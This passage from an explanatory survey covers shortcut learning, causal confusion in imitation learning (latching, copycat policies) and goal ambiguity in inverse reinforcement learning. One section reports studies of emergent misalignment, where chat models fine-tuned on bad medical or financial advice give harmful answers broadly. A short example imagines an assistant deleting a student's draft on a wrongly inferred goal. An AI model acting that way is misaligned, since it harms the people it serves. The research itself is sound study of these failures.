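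The training procedure also affects which features a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on colored digits and found that they learned the color quickly and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on color, while smaller batches made them rely on it less. Since batch size is not part of the architecture, a prior based only on random weights cannot explain its effect.

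In Li and colleagues' theory, training on the full dataset at every step favors the shortcut, while training in small batches favors the core feature. They assume that separate parts of the network already handle the two features, which may be too simple, at least for larger image classifiers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) exposed some blocks of layers to misleading data and others to clean data, and found that no single block accounted for the shortcut. Early layers mostly encoded the misleading feature, while later layers mostly lost the useful ones. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they doubt a general fix that targets particular layers will work.

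### Narrow and general misalignment

A similar choice between solutions arises in language models. When developers fine-tune a chat model on harmful examples from one domain, such as insecure code, the model can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A narrower solution, in which the model gives harmful answers only in that domain, would also fit the training data.

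In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why training finds the general solution. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Soligo and colleagues first tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned by mixing in good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned when one sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

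Adding a penalty to the training loss produced a model that gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to questions outside medicine. It had to be strong, because with a weaker penalty the model could seem misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up the learned weight changes made it generally misaligned.

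Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups. One added a single vector to the model's internal activations, and the other two added small trainable matrices of different sizes. They used three tests:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution to a range of norms and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm.
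- **Stability.** They added random noise to the learned weights. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- **Continued training.** They removed the KL penalty and kept training from the narrow solution. The model became generally misaligned.

Even with each solution at its best norm, the general one had a slightly lower loss on the medical training data, so the result does not isolate a simplicity prior. Minimizing the loss would be enough to explain why the model left the narrow solution once the penalty was removed.

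The higher loss leaves open whether another narrow solution could fit as well as the general one. Soligo and colleagues found their narrow solution by training on two objectives at once, and the second did not reward a better fit to the medical data. The loss may be higher because a narrow model, unlike a general one, has to distinguish medical questions from others. If it assigns only a 95% probability to a question about jaw pain being medical, it leaves some probability for good advice, which adds about 0.07 bits of loss compared with a general model that gives bad advice with probability 1.

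This case concerns how broadly a behavior generalizes, not a mistaken cause. Both solutions answer medical questions with bad advice, and they differ only on questions outside the training support. Choosing between them is more like choosing between "always brake" and "brake when the light is on" than choosing between a pedestrian and a light as the reason to brake. In the small code for braking rules, each extra condition also made the rule longer.

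In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They then looked for runs that were better aligned than another run despite equal or lower training loss. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest such advantage was only about 1.5 points on a 100-point alignment scale. Larger gaps appeared on smaller sets of questions but shrank with more questions, so they were probably mostly noise.

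This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' results, because every schedule minimized the same loss and none penalized changes outside finance. It covers only one model and one dataset, and it does not show that training cannot find a narrow solution.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first round misaligned the model, but about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse this. The second round of bad advice had little effect.

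The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden changes in the learned weights that earlier work had reported.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle. Their evidence is strongest against claims about how quickly a model recovers and whether the recovery lasts. They reproduced the initial effect but did not compare narrow and general solutions, so they did not test the efficiency and stability results. But their length artifact shows that a superficial property of the training data can affect which behavior a model learns.

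### Where the measures disagree

In these studies, "simple" refers to several different properties, and even the two-weight example distinguishes them. The table shows which fit each measure favors when y = x₁, first with x₂ = 10x₁ and then with x₂ measured in units a hundred times larger.

| Measure | x₂ = 10x₁ | x₂ = 0.1x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | y = x₁ | y = x₁ |
| Norm | 99% from x₂ | 99% from x₁ |
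| Speed of learning from zero weights | x₂ first | x₁ first |
| Flatness | no preference | no preference |

Flatness is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. In a linear model with squared error, the loss has the same curvature everywhere, so every perfect fit is equally flat.

In deeper networks, solutions differ in flatness, and flatter ones often generalize better. But Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier work objecting that rescaling the weights can make a flat solution sharp without changing the function. For example, suppose a model predicts y = abx, and the only training example is x = 1 with y = 1. The weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both compute y = x. With a loss of ½(ab − 1)², the total curvature at a perfect fit is a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The squared norm is also a² + b², so it changes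 with rescaling too. Program length stays the same if it measures the function and not the weights.

Norm also poorly predicts which features Shah and colleagues' networks use. On separable data, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which corresponds to the smallest norm. In their dataset, a wide margin requires all 50 features, but the trained networks used only one.

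Networks do not always end up relying on the feature they learn fastest. Li and colleagues' networks learned color first but later relied mainly on the digit. Teney and colleagues' networks shifted in the opposite direction, from relying on the more complex photographs back to relying on the simple digits.

In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the general solution is simpler than the narrow one by most measures. It has fewer conditions, needs a smaller norm and is more stable under noise. But it changes the model's behavior more, with a KL divergence from the original model about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. The narrow solution is therefore simpler if simplicity means changing the model's answers as little as possible.

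The measures can also conflict in the brake light example. By program length or the number of linear pieces, the light rule is simpler, because a single threshold on a few pixels can detect the lamp. But a nearby pedestrian covers far more pixels than the lamp, and in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, covering more pixels made a feature more available. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger without training the network.

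## What happens when an imitating policy acts on the wrong cue

A driving policy's actions change what its camera records. If the policy relies on a wrong cue that reflects its own past actions, one mistake can lead to a long run of mistakes. By contrast, when an image classifier relies on a shortcut, a mistake on one image has no effect on the next.

### How one mistake repeats itself

Because of the one-frame lag described earlier, the light in each recorded frame shows the driver's previous action. Drivers brake for many frames in a row, so the light predicts the next action well, and the policy learns to follow it. Once the policy controls the pedal, the light shows the policy's own previous action, so a failure to brake in one frame leads to another in the next.

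In 1,000 recorded frames with two stops of fifty frames each, the light rule, which brakes when the brake light is already on, makes four mistakes. When it drives the car and pedestrians take just as long to cross, it misses all 100 frames in which it should brake. If a glitch makes it brake once, it never releases the brake. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this as latching and notes that several self-driving projects have run into it.

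The loop starts only after a first mistake. Suppose a policy picks the driver's action in every state the driver ever reaches, and starts from the same states in the same world. Its first action matches the driver's, so it reaches the same second state, where its action matches again, and so on. It never reaches a state where its rule and the driver's give different actions, so an exact tie between the two rules on the driver's states does no harm by itself.

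The exact tie in the original brake light table is dangerous for a different reason. The recorded input in that table already contains the action that the policy has to predict. On the road, the policy must brake before the light comes on, so the first frame with a pedestrian shows the light still off, a combination that never appears in the training data.

### How fast the mistakes add up

Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π* is the expert. Suppose π disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for behavioral cloning:

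J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The chance that the policy makes any mistake during the run is at most Tε, and after a mistake it may incur the maximum loss at up to T steps. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

The bound improves if ε is the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the extra cost is at most Tε. If one wrong action can cause a crash that nobody can undo, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

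For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 100. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training, it always receives the correct previous item, but when it runs on its own, it receives its previous prediction. With two possible items, one mistake then makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake cancels it. For this run length and error rate, their formula gives about 47 expected mistakes, roughly half of T²ε.

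The two bounds use the same symbol for different error rates. The light rule's error rate is 0.4% on the driver's frames but 10% on frames from its own driving, so the second bound doesn't make the rule safer. That bound does give a reason to train on the states the learner reaches. The DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues does this by running the policy, asking the expert what to do in each state it reaches, and retraining on all the data so far. Under some conditions, the extra cost then grows in proportion to T instead of T².

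### Policies that see their previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested whether a trace of the previous action is enough to cause this failure. They used MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning.

For each task, the researchers trained policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action in the input. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number in the input, and the comparison policy received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen.

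All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw its previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would select the worse player.

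De Haan and colleagues also checked whether a standard causal discovery method could find the real causes of the expert's actions in the MountainCar recordings. The method counts an input as a cause only if it still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On their own, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits about the action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the method would reject all three as causes.

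The real causes, the car's position and speed, fail this test because they follow exactly from its previous state and action and so add no new information. This violates the faithfulness assumption. The previous action is already part of the known past, so it must also add zero bits, and the 0.027 bits measured for it are presumably estimation error.

### A cue that fits better

The strongest driving evidence de Haan and colleagues cite is from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. One policy also received the car's recent path. Each policy then drove in eight new locations, and the game's AI stepped in whenever the car got stuck for 30 seconds.

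| Policy | Validation perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far between interventions. The collision rates vary a lot, so they are weaker evidence. (The perplexities must be average negative log likelihoods, which is how Wang and colleagues describe them, since a true perplexity is never below 1.)

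This failure happened even though the training data included some recoveries from mistakes. Every 30 seconds, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the expert's controls and recorded how the expert got back on course.

In both Pong and this driving task, the wrong cue fits the data better, so a simplicity prior is not deciding between equally good fits. If the perplexities use natural logarithms, using history saves about 0.22 bits per frame, or about 560,000 bits over the training set. The policy without history would have the lower total description length only if the policy itself took over 560,000 fewer bits to describe. As in the glare example, more recordings of the same kind would only increase the wrong cue's advantage in fit.

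History probably helps prediction because it provides information missing from the current image. For instance, the game's navigation system follows a route, and the recent path shows that the car has begun to turn. When the policy drives, the recent path shows only what the policy itself has begun to do.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of this failure. A single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give a policy several recent frames. But the policy can also work out the expert's previous action from those frames. If the expert tends to repeat actions, the policy can easily get a low training error by repeating the previous one.

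Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that copies the previous action gets every frame right except the one in which the driver switches from brake to throttle. When that policy drives, it stays stopped after the light turns green because its previous action was always to brake.

To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. They used six simulated robots and hid the robots' velocities, so a policy needed at least two frames to estimate them. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, with squared error about 3 to 38 times lower. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. This correlation rests on only six tasks, and a robot that has fallen over may be predictable for reasons other than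 copying.

Two frames were still better than one in five of the six tasks, because the velocities matter. The remaining problem is to keep the velocity information while removing the copying.

Withholding the previous action may not be enough. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a flight controller learns to copy its last velocity command, and when the designers withhold that command, the controller relies on the measured velocity instead. Wen and colleagues remove information about the previous action from the network's internal representation. They split the policy into an encoder, which turns the frames into a representation e_t, and a decoder, which turns e_t into the action a_t. They train a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action a_(t−1) from e_t, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail.

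Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, since the right next action is often the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action as well. The encoder then maximizes

H(a_(t−1) | e_t, a_t),

the uncertainty that remains about the previous action when one knows both the representation and the next action. It gains nothing by hiding information that the two actions share, because the adversary already has it. Wen and colleagues also add an information bottleneck, which penalizes each bit that passes from the encoder to the decoder.

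In Hopper, the average reward rose from 293 with ordinary cloning to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. In Humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet in experiments with images.

The policies that earned more reward fit the demonstrations less closely. With the adversary alone, squared error on held-out Hopper demonstrations was more than ten times that of ordinary cloning, but the reward was more than twice as high. The bottleneck alone also helped in most tasks, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a penalty on the description length of the representation. That penalty applies to the bits passed to the decoder at each step rather than the bits needed to describe the policy, so it differs from the simplicity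 prior over rules.

### The objection that this is only covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, a common cause that makes irrelevant parts of the observation correlate with the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues reply that confounding requires P(a | do(s)) to differ from P(a | s), where s is the policy's full input and a is the expert's action. They argue that the two probabilities are equal in de Haan and colleagues' tasks because the learner can observe every variable.

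If the recordings also cover every state and the policy class includes the expert's rule, cloning is consistent, meaning it converges to the expert's policy as the data grow. On this view, the problem is covariate shift. Limited data or a restricted policy class leaves some error, and the feedback loop leads the policy into the states where that error is concentrated.

The light rule with a one-frame lag fits this account well. All four combinations of pedestrian and light occur in the recordings, if only briefly, so a flexible learner with enough data would find the driver's rule. Spencer and colleagues measure the shift by C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. They prove that the cloned policy's performance falls short of the expert's by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. In 1,000 frames, there is a pedestrian ahead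 with the light off in 2 frames under the driver and 100 under the light rule, so C is 50. With u = 1 and ε = 0.004, the bound is 200 mistakes, twice the actual number.

They also repeated some of the experiments, using 25 expert runs per task and what they describe as stronger optimization. In MountainCar, the average reward was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, compared with −99.6 for the expert, so the previous action did no harm. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the average fell from 5,349 to 4,451 when the previous action was included, but the results varied too much to be sure the drop was real. Their comparison leaves out Hopper and the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues also found failures.

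A later result supports the optimistic part of the objection. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the expert's actions, up to a constant factor. Suppose the policy class contains the expert's rule, and the expert is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step. Then the extra cost after n demonstrations is at most proportional to

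T × log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The cost therefore grows with T, not T². The term log|Π| is, again up to a constant factor, the number of bits it takes to pick one policy from the class.

The improvement comes from counting whole demonstrations instead of single frames. The lagged light rule makes a mistake in every demonstration that contains a stop, so a learner that also considers the driver's rule can quickly reject the lagged one. Foster and colleagues prove that expert queries cannot improve on this bound without further assumptions. But they think that cloning really is unstable in practice, and that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

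### States the expert never visits

One reply to Spencer and colleagues is that real recordings rarely have full support. A policy with no error would stay in the states the expert visits, but any real policy has some error, which can take it to a state outside the recordings, where P(a | s) is undefined. What the policy does there depends on its prior, so it again matters which rule is simpler. Spencer and colleagues agree that when the policy class lacks the expert's rule and the expert leaves some states unvisited, cloning can incur T²ε and only further help from the expert can fix it.

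Policies that use long histories are especially vulnerable to acting on the wrong cue, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BPP* with a simulated robot that has to enter the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change each time. The robot must remember how many buttons it has pressed, because the current image does not show this.

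Sobol Mark and colleagues added a training task that should have been ideal, asking the network to predict the number of buttons pressed so far. Its accuracy rose on unseen expert runs, but on the policy's own runs the accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had learned to predict the count from features of expert histories that no longer indicated it once the policy had made mistakes. They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage of histories, not the training objective.

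Predicting more actions at a time, a common technique, made the failure less severe. Policies that predicted 50 actions performed much better than policies that predicted 10, even when the robot executed only 10 of the 50 before predicting again. This may be because repeating the previous action is a poor way to predict 50 steps ahead. The error in the button count was still 2.9 times as high on the policy's own runs as on expert runs, compared with 7.2 times for the shorter predictions.

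A policy can also fail in situations its training data didn't cover, even when its own actions didn't cause them. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the six cubes.

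### Causes that only the expert can see

The other reply concerns hidden causes, where Spencer and colleagues accept the causal argument. If the expert responds to something the recordings leave out, cloning can fail even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a variable that reflects the hidden cause can then predict the expert's action without influencing it.

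*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a simulation of a four-legged robot walking through a windy maze. The wind also disturbs the robot's compass. Policies that use the compass reading mix up the wind's effect with the robot's true heading, and they steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction. Causal methods leave out the compass and navigate by position, joint angles and velocities.

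*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) shows how bad the ambiguity can get. In its setting, the expert sees a context that is missing from the recordings, but the learner sees the context when it acts. Some contexts may also be more or less common for the learner than they were for the expert.

Suppose a log shows a delivery driver turning left at a junction on 70% of trips and right on 30%, but not where each trip was going. The driver may turn left for the depot and right for home, with 70% of trips going to the depot. Or the driver may do the reverse, with 70% of trips going home. Both explanations fit the log perfectly. A self-driving car that is given its destination but follows the wrong explanation takes the wrong turn every time.

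Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the context does not affect how actions change the state, and there are at least as many contexts as actions, there are always two expert policies that the data cannot distinguish. The one that is best under one reward is the worst possible under another. In the example, knowing that 70% of the driver's trips went to the depot would be enough to distinguish the two policies, but if the share were 50%, knowing it would not help.

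The problem is solvable in other cases. If the reward does not depend on the context, and every context the learner meets also occurred in the expert's data, any policy that reproduces the expert's overall pattern of states and actions is optimal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that hidden causes generally make the expert's policy impossible to identify, but recovers it by assuming that the hidden noise affects only a limited number of steps and is added to the action.

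### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A hidden cause can also create a feedback loop. In the prize-or-frog example, Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can wrongly treat its own choice of box as evidence about where the prize is, an error that grows over many steps.

Suppose 10% of roads are icy, and the expert knows which. The expert drives slowly at 90% of steps on an icy road and at 10% on a dry one. A model trained to imitate the expert cannot see the ice, so it has to infer it from past actions. If the model happens to drive slowly at the first step and treats this as the expert's choice, its probability of ice rises from 10% to 50%. After a second slow step it is 90%, and after a third about 99%. The model now drives slowly because it did so before, even though its own actions gave it no information about the road.

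For a hidden condition θ, an action a and an observation o, Ortega and colleagues trace the error to one factor in Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The correct formula includes the factor P(a | θ) when the expert chose the action, because the expert knew θ. An action the model chose is an intervention, so the factor should be left out. The probability of ice then stays at 10% until the model observes evidence, such as a skid.

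The model in this example predicts the expert's actions as well as anyone can without seeing the road. If it acts by sampling from its own predictions, its sequences of fast and slow steps look like the expert's but are unrelated to where the ice is. Predicting the same recordings better would not fix this. Ortega and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary confounding in the data because it arises only when the model starts to act.

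### Correcting a robot's base model

A recent case gives the model a different cue to copy. Guo and colleagues start with a large pretrained robot policy, the base model, and leave it unchanged. They train a small network, the residual head, whose output they add to the base model's action. When the robot goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and the head learns the difference

Δ* = a_h − a_b,

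where a_h is the operator's action and a_b the action that the base model would have taken.

It seems natural to give the head a_b as an input, since that is what it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this makes the task equivalent to cloning the operator. For any head Δ, let f = a_b + Δ be the combined policy. Then

Δ − Δ* = f − a_h,

so the head's error equals the combined policy's error on every example. If the head can be any function of its inputs, each f corresponds to exactly one Δ. A head is therefore optimal if and only if the combined policy is an optimal clone of the operator.

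From this they conclude that causal confusion is inevitable. The head receives the base model's action, a_b, as input and can learn to subtract it. This cancels the base model's contribution, so the head must learn the operator's entire action from a few takeovers. They add that no amount of data removes this shortcut. Their remedy is to withhold a_b and give the head only the size of the base model's proposed step.

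On a real robot that plugs three kinds of connector into a power strip, two hours of human takeovers raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, or from 3 to 16 out of 30 attempts. Retraining the base model on the same amount of human work raised it to 20.0%. These results are for the whole system, which also includes a new way of computing the training labels. A simulated task, placing a thermal pad on a target, isolates the effect of the input. The base model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time and the full system 95.0%. Adding a_b as an input to the full system lowered its success rate to 40.0%, although it still covered more of the target on average than the base model alone.

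The experiment supports the remedy, at least for this task, but the theorem does not show that the head will cancel the base model. The clone in the theorem also receives the base model's output, a_b, so it can build on the base model instead of replacing it. For example, if the operator always moves the gripper 2 mm to the right of where the base model would put it, the head Δ = 2 mm fits every takeover, and the corresponding clone is f = a_b + 2 mm.

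The theorem also doesn't explain why withholding a_b helps. Guo and colleagues define a_b, the base model's action, as a function of the camera images, the robot's state and the instruction. With a fixed instruction, a head that can be any function of the images and the state could compute a_b and subtract it, so the same equivalence holds even when a_b is withheld.

The remedy does change how many bits it takes to describe the cancellation. With a_b as an input, the description is just "subtract a_b". Without it, the head would need its own copy of the base model, which is too large for a small network to contain, so a small correction is much easier to learn than a complete replacement. This explanation depends on the head's limited capacity and its preference for simple functions. The theorem includes neither, because it allows every function.

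## Wrong goals that explain the same behaviour

A cloned policy has little guidance in situations its recordings do not cover. One response, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the goal behind the expert's actions and work out what that goal requires in the new situation. A system that has learned that a driver brakes to avoid hitting people can brake for a pedestrian whether or not the light is on. However, different goals can explain the same actions. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, this remains true even when the observer knows what the expert would do in every possible situation.

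### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behavior into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p represents how the person tries to get it, including all their skills and biases, and is a function from rewards to policies. A decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

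For example, suppose a driver brakes for hazards by day but not at night. The natural explanation is that the driver wants to avoid hazards and can't see them in the dark. But at least four other pairs produce exactly the same driving. The last column shows what a driving assistant would do if it took over the pedals and maximized the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
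| By day, take the action with the higher reward; at night, drive on | 1 for braking | always brakes |
| Indifferent: ignore the reward and do what the driver does | 0 for everything | has no preference |
| Greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the driver does | brakes only by day |
| Anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the driver does | brakes only at night |
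| By day, take the action with the lower reward; at night, drive on | −1 for braking | never brakes |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, because the indifferent planner outputs π whatever the reward is. In the example, if each reward value is −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 reward functions for the two states and two actions. A planner maps each reward function to one of four policies, so there are 4^81 planners, and for each reward function 4^80 of them output the driver's policy. An observer who starts with all planners equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward from watching the driver.

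Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The same actions can also be optimal under two different rewards in one environment, but if the person always acts optimally, we can tell the rewards apart by watching that person in enough other environments. When the person's rationality is unknown, more environments don't help, because a planner can account for any behaviour in them too.

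### Why the wrong pairs have short descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior based on Kolmogorov complexity fails to rule out such strange explanations.

Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes n bits, and simple operations such as "apply this planner to this reward" take at most 50 bits each.

- Any compatible pair takes at least n − 50 bits. Otherwise one could describe the pair, add the instruction to apply the planner to the reward, and get a description of the policy shorter than n bits.
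- The indifferent pair takes at most n + 100 bits. One describes the policy, adds "ignore the reward and do this", and attaches a reward of zero.

The indifferent pair is therefore within 150 bits of the shortest possible pair. The greedy pair is too, because its reward is also easy to build from the policy. The anti-greedy pair needs only one more operation to reverse both signs.

If a planner and reward pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats each reward as p would treat its negative. The last row of the table is the natural explanation with its signs reversed in this way. The description lengths of the two pairs differ by at most the 50 bits needed to reverse the signs, and which pair is shorter depends on the language used to describe them.

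Even if the pairs are close in length, the prior can strongly favor the reasonable one. If the reasonable pair were the shortest and the indifferent pair were 150 bits longer, the reasonable pair would have 2^150 times the weight of the indifferent pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion therefore also requires the reasonable pair to be longer than the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, which they call degenerate.

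"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" gives three reasons to expect that a correct decomposition of human behavior into preferences and biases will be complex. First, people's biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full decomposition would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product. Second, judgments about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so choosing a decomposition takes information that the behavior doesn't contain. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and have not found one.

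The first argument is weak on its own, because the policy already contains the effects of every bias. If people act by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest description of the policy might be the reasonable pair. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer, because it would contain that description plus a wrapper.

The argument about variable judgments is stronger. A reasonable pair determines how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one, while for the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere. Unless a short program can compute the shortfalls from the policy, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. But if there are 1,000 equally reasonable pairs, each about 10 bits longer than a degenerate one, together they have about as much weight as the degenerate one. A learner that averages over explanations would then lose less than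 one that picks the shortest.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy | Proved |
| The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs fit exactly | Proved |
| These pairs are close to the shortest possible | Proved for a "reasonable" language |
| Reversing both signs hardly changes the length | Proved for a "reasonable" language |
| The reasonable pair is longer than the shortest pairs | Conjectured |

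A language is "reasonable" here if converting between pairs adds at most c bits, for some c that seems low enough. Some such condition is necessary because one can always build a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol.

Counting computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner looks slower because it runs the policy once for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this difference disappears if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths would exclude the degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

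### Assumptions about rationality

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action a in state s is

P(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action. If braking is worth 2 units more than driving on, the driver brakes 88% of the time. This works for occasional random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Applied to the driver who never brakes at night, it leads to the conclusion that the driver prefers not to.

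*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so the student can write it again.

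They tested whether a neural network could learn the planner along with the reward. The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents in small mazes, some optimal and others shortsighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, with and without random mistakes. They ran two versions, each with a different assumption to rule out the degenerate solutions. The first trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards before inferring new ones. The second had no known rewards, so it started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and reward together. They scored each inferred reward by the true reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing it, as a share of the maximum.

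| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Planner fixed as Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner fixed as optimal | 67.0% |
| Planner learned without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

Without the near-optimal start, the inferred reward was almost useless, yet the pair predicted behavior better. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in mazes with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. Selecting the model that best predicts behavior would therefore have selected the one with the worse goal. (The published score is 2.6% for every one of the twelve demonstrators, which is odd, but a variant that trained planner and reward in alternation also failed, at −3.9%.)

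So an assumption weaker than exact or Boltzmann rationality can be enough, at least in mazes with simulated people. But when the demonstrator was optimal, the learned planners recovered roughly 87% of the possible reward, while an exact model of optimal planning recovered 98.1%. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that the errors of the neural planner outweigh the benefit of learning the biases.

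The useful assumption can be that people are irrational in a particular way. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from the choice which one is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows that this person is optimistic learns more from them than from the rational person.

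### Evidence other than behavior

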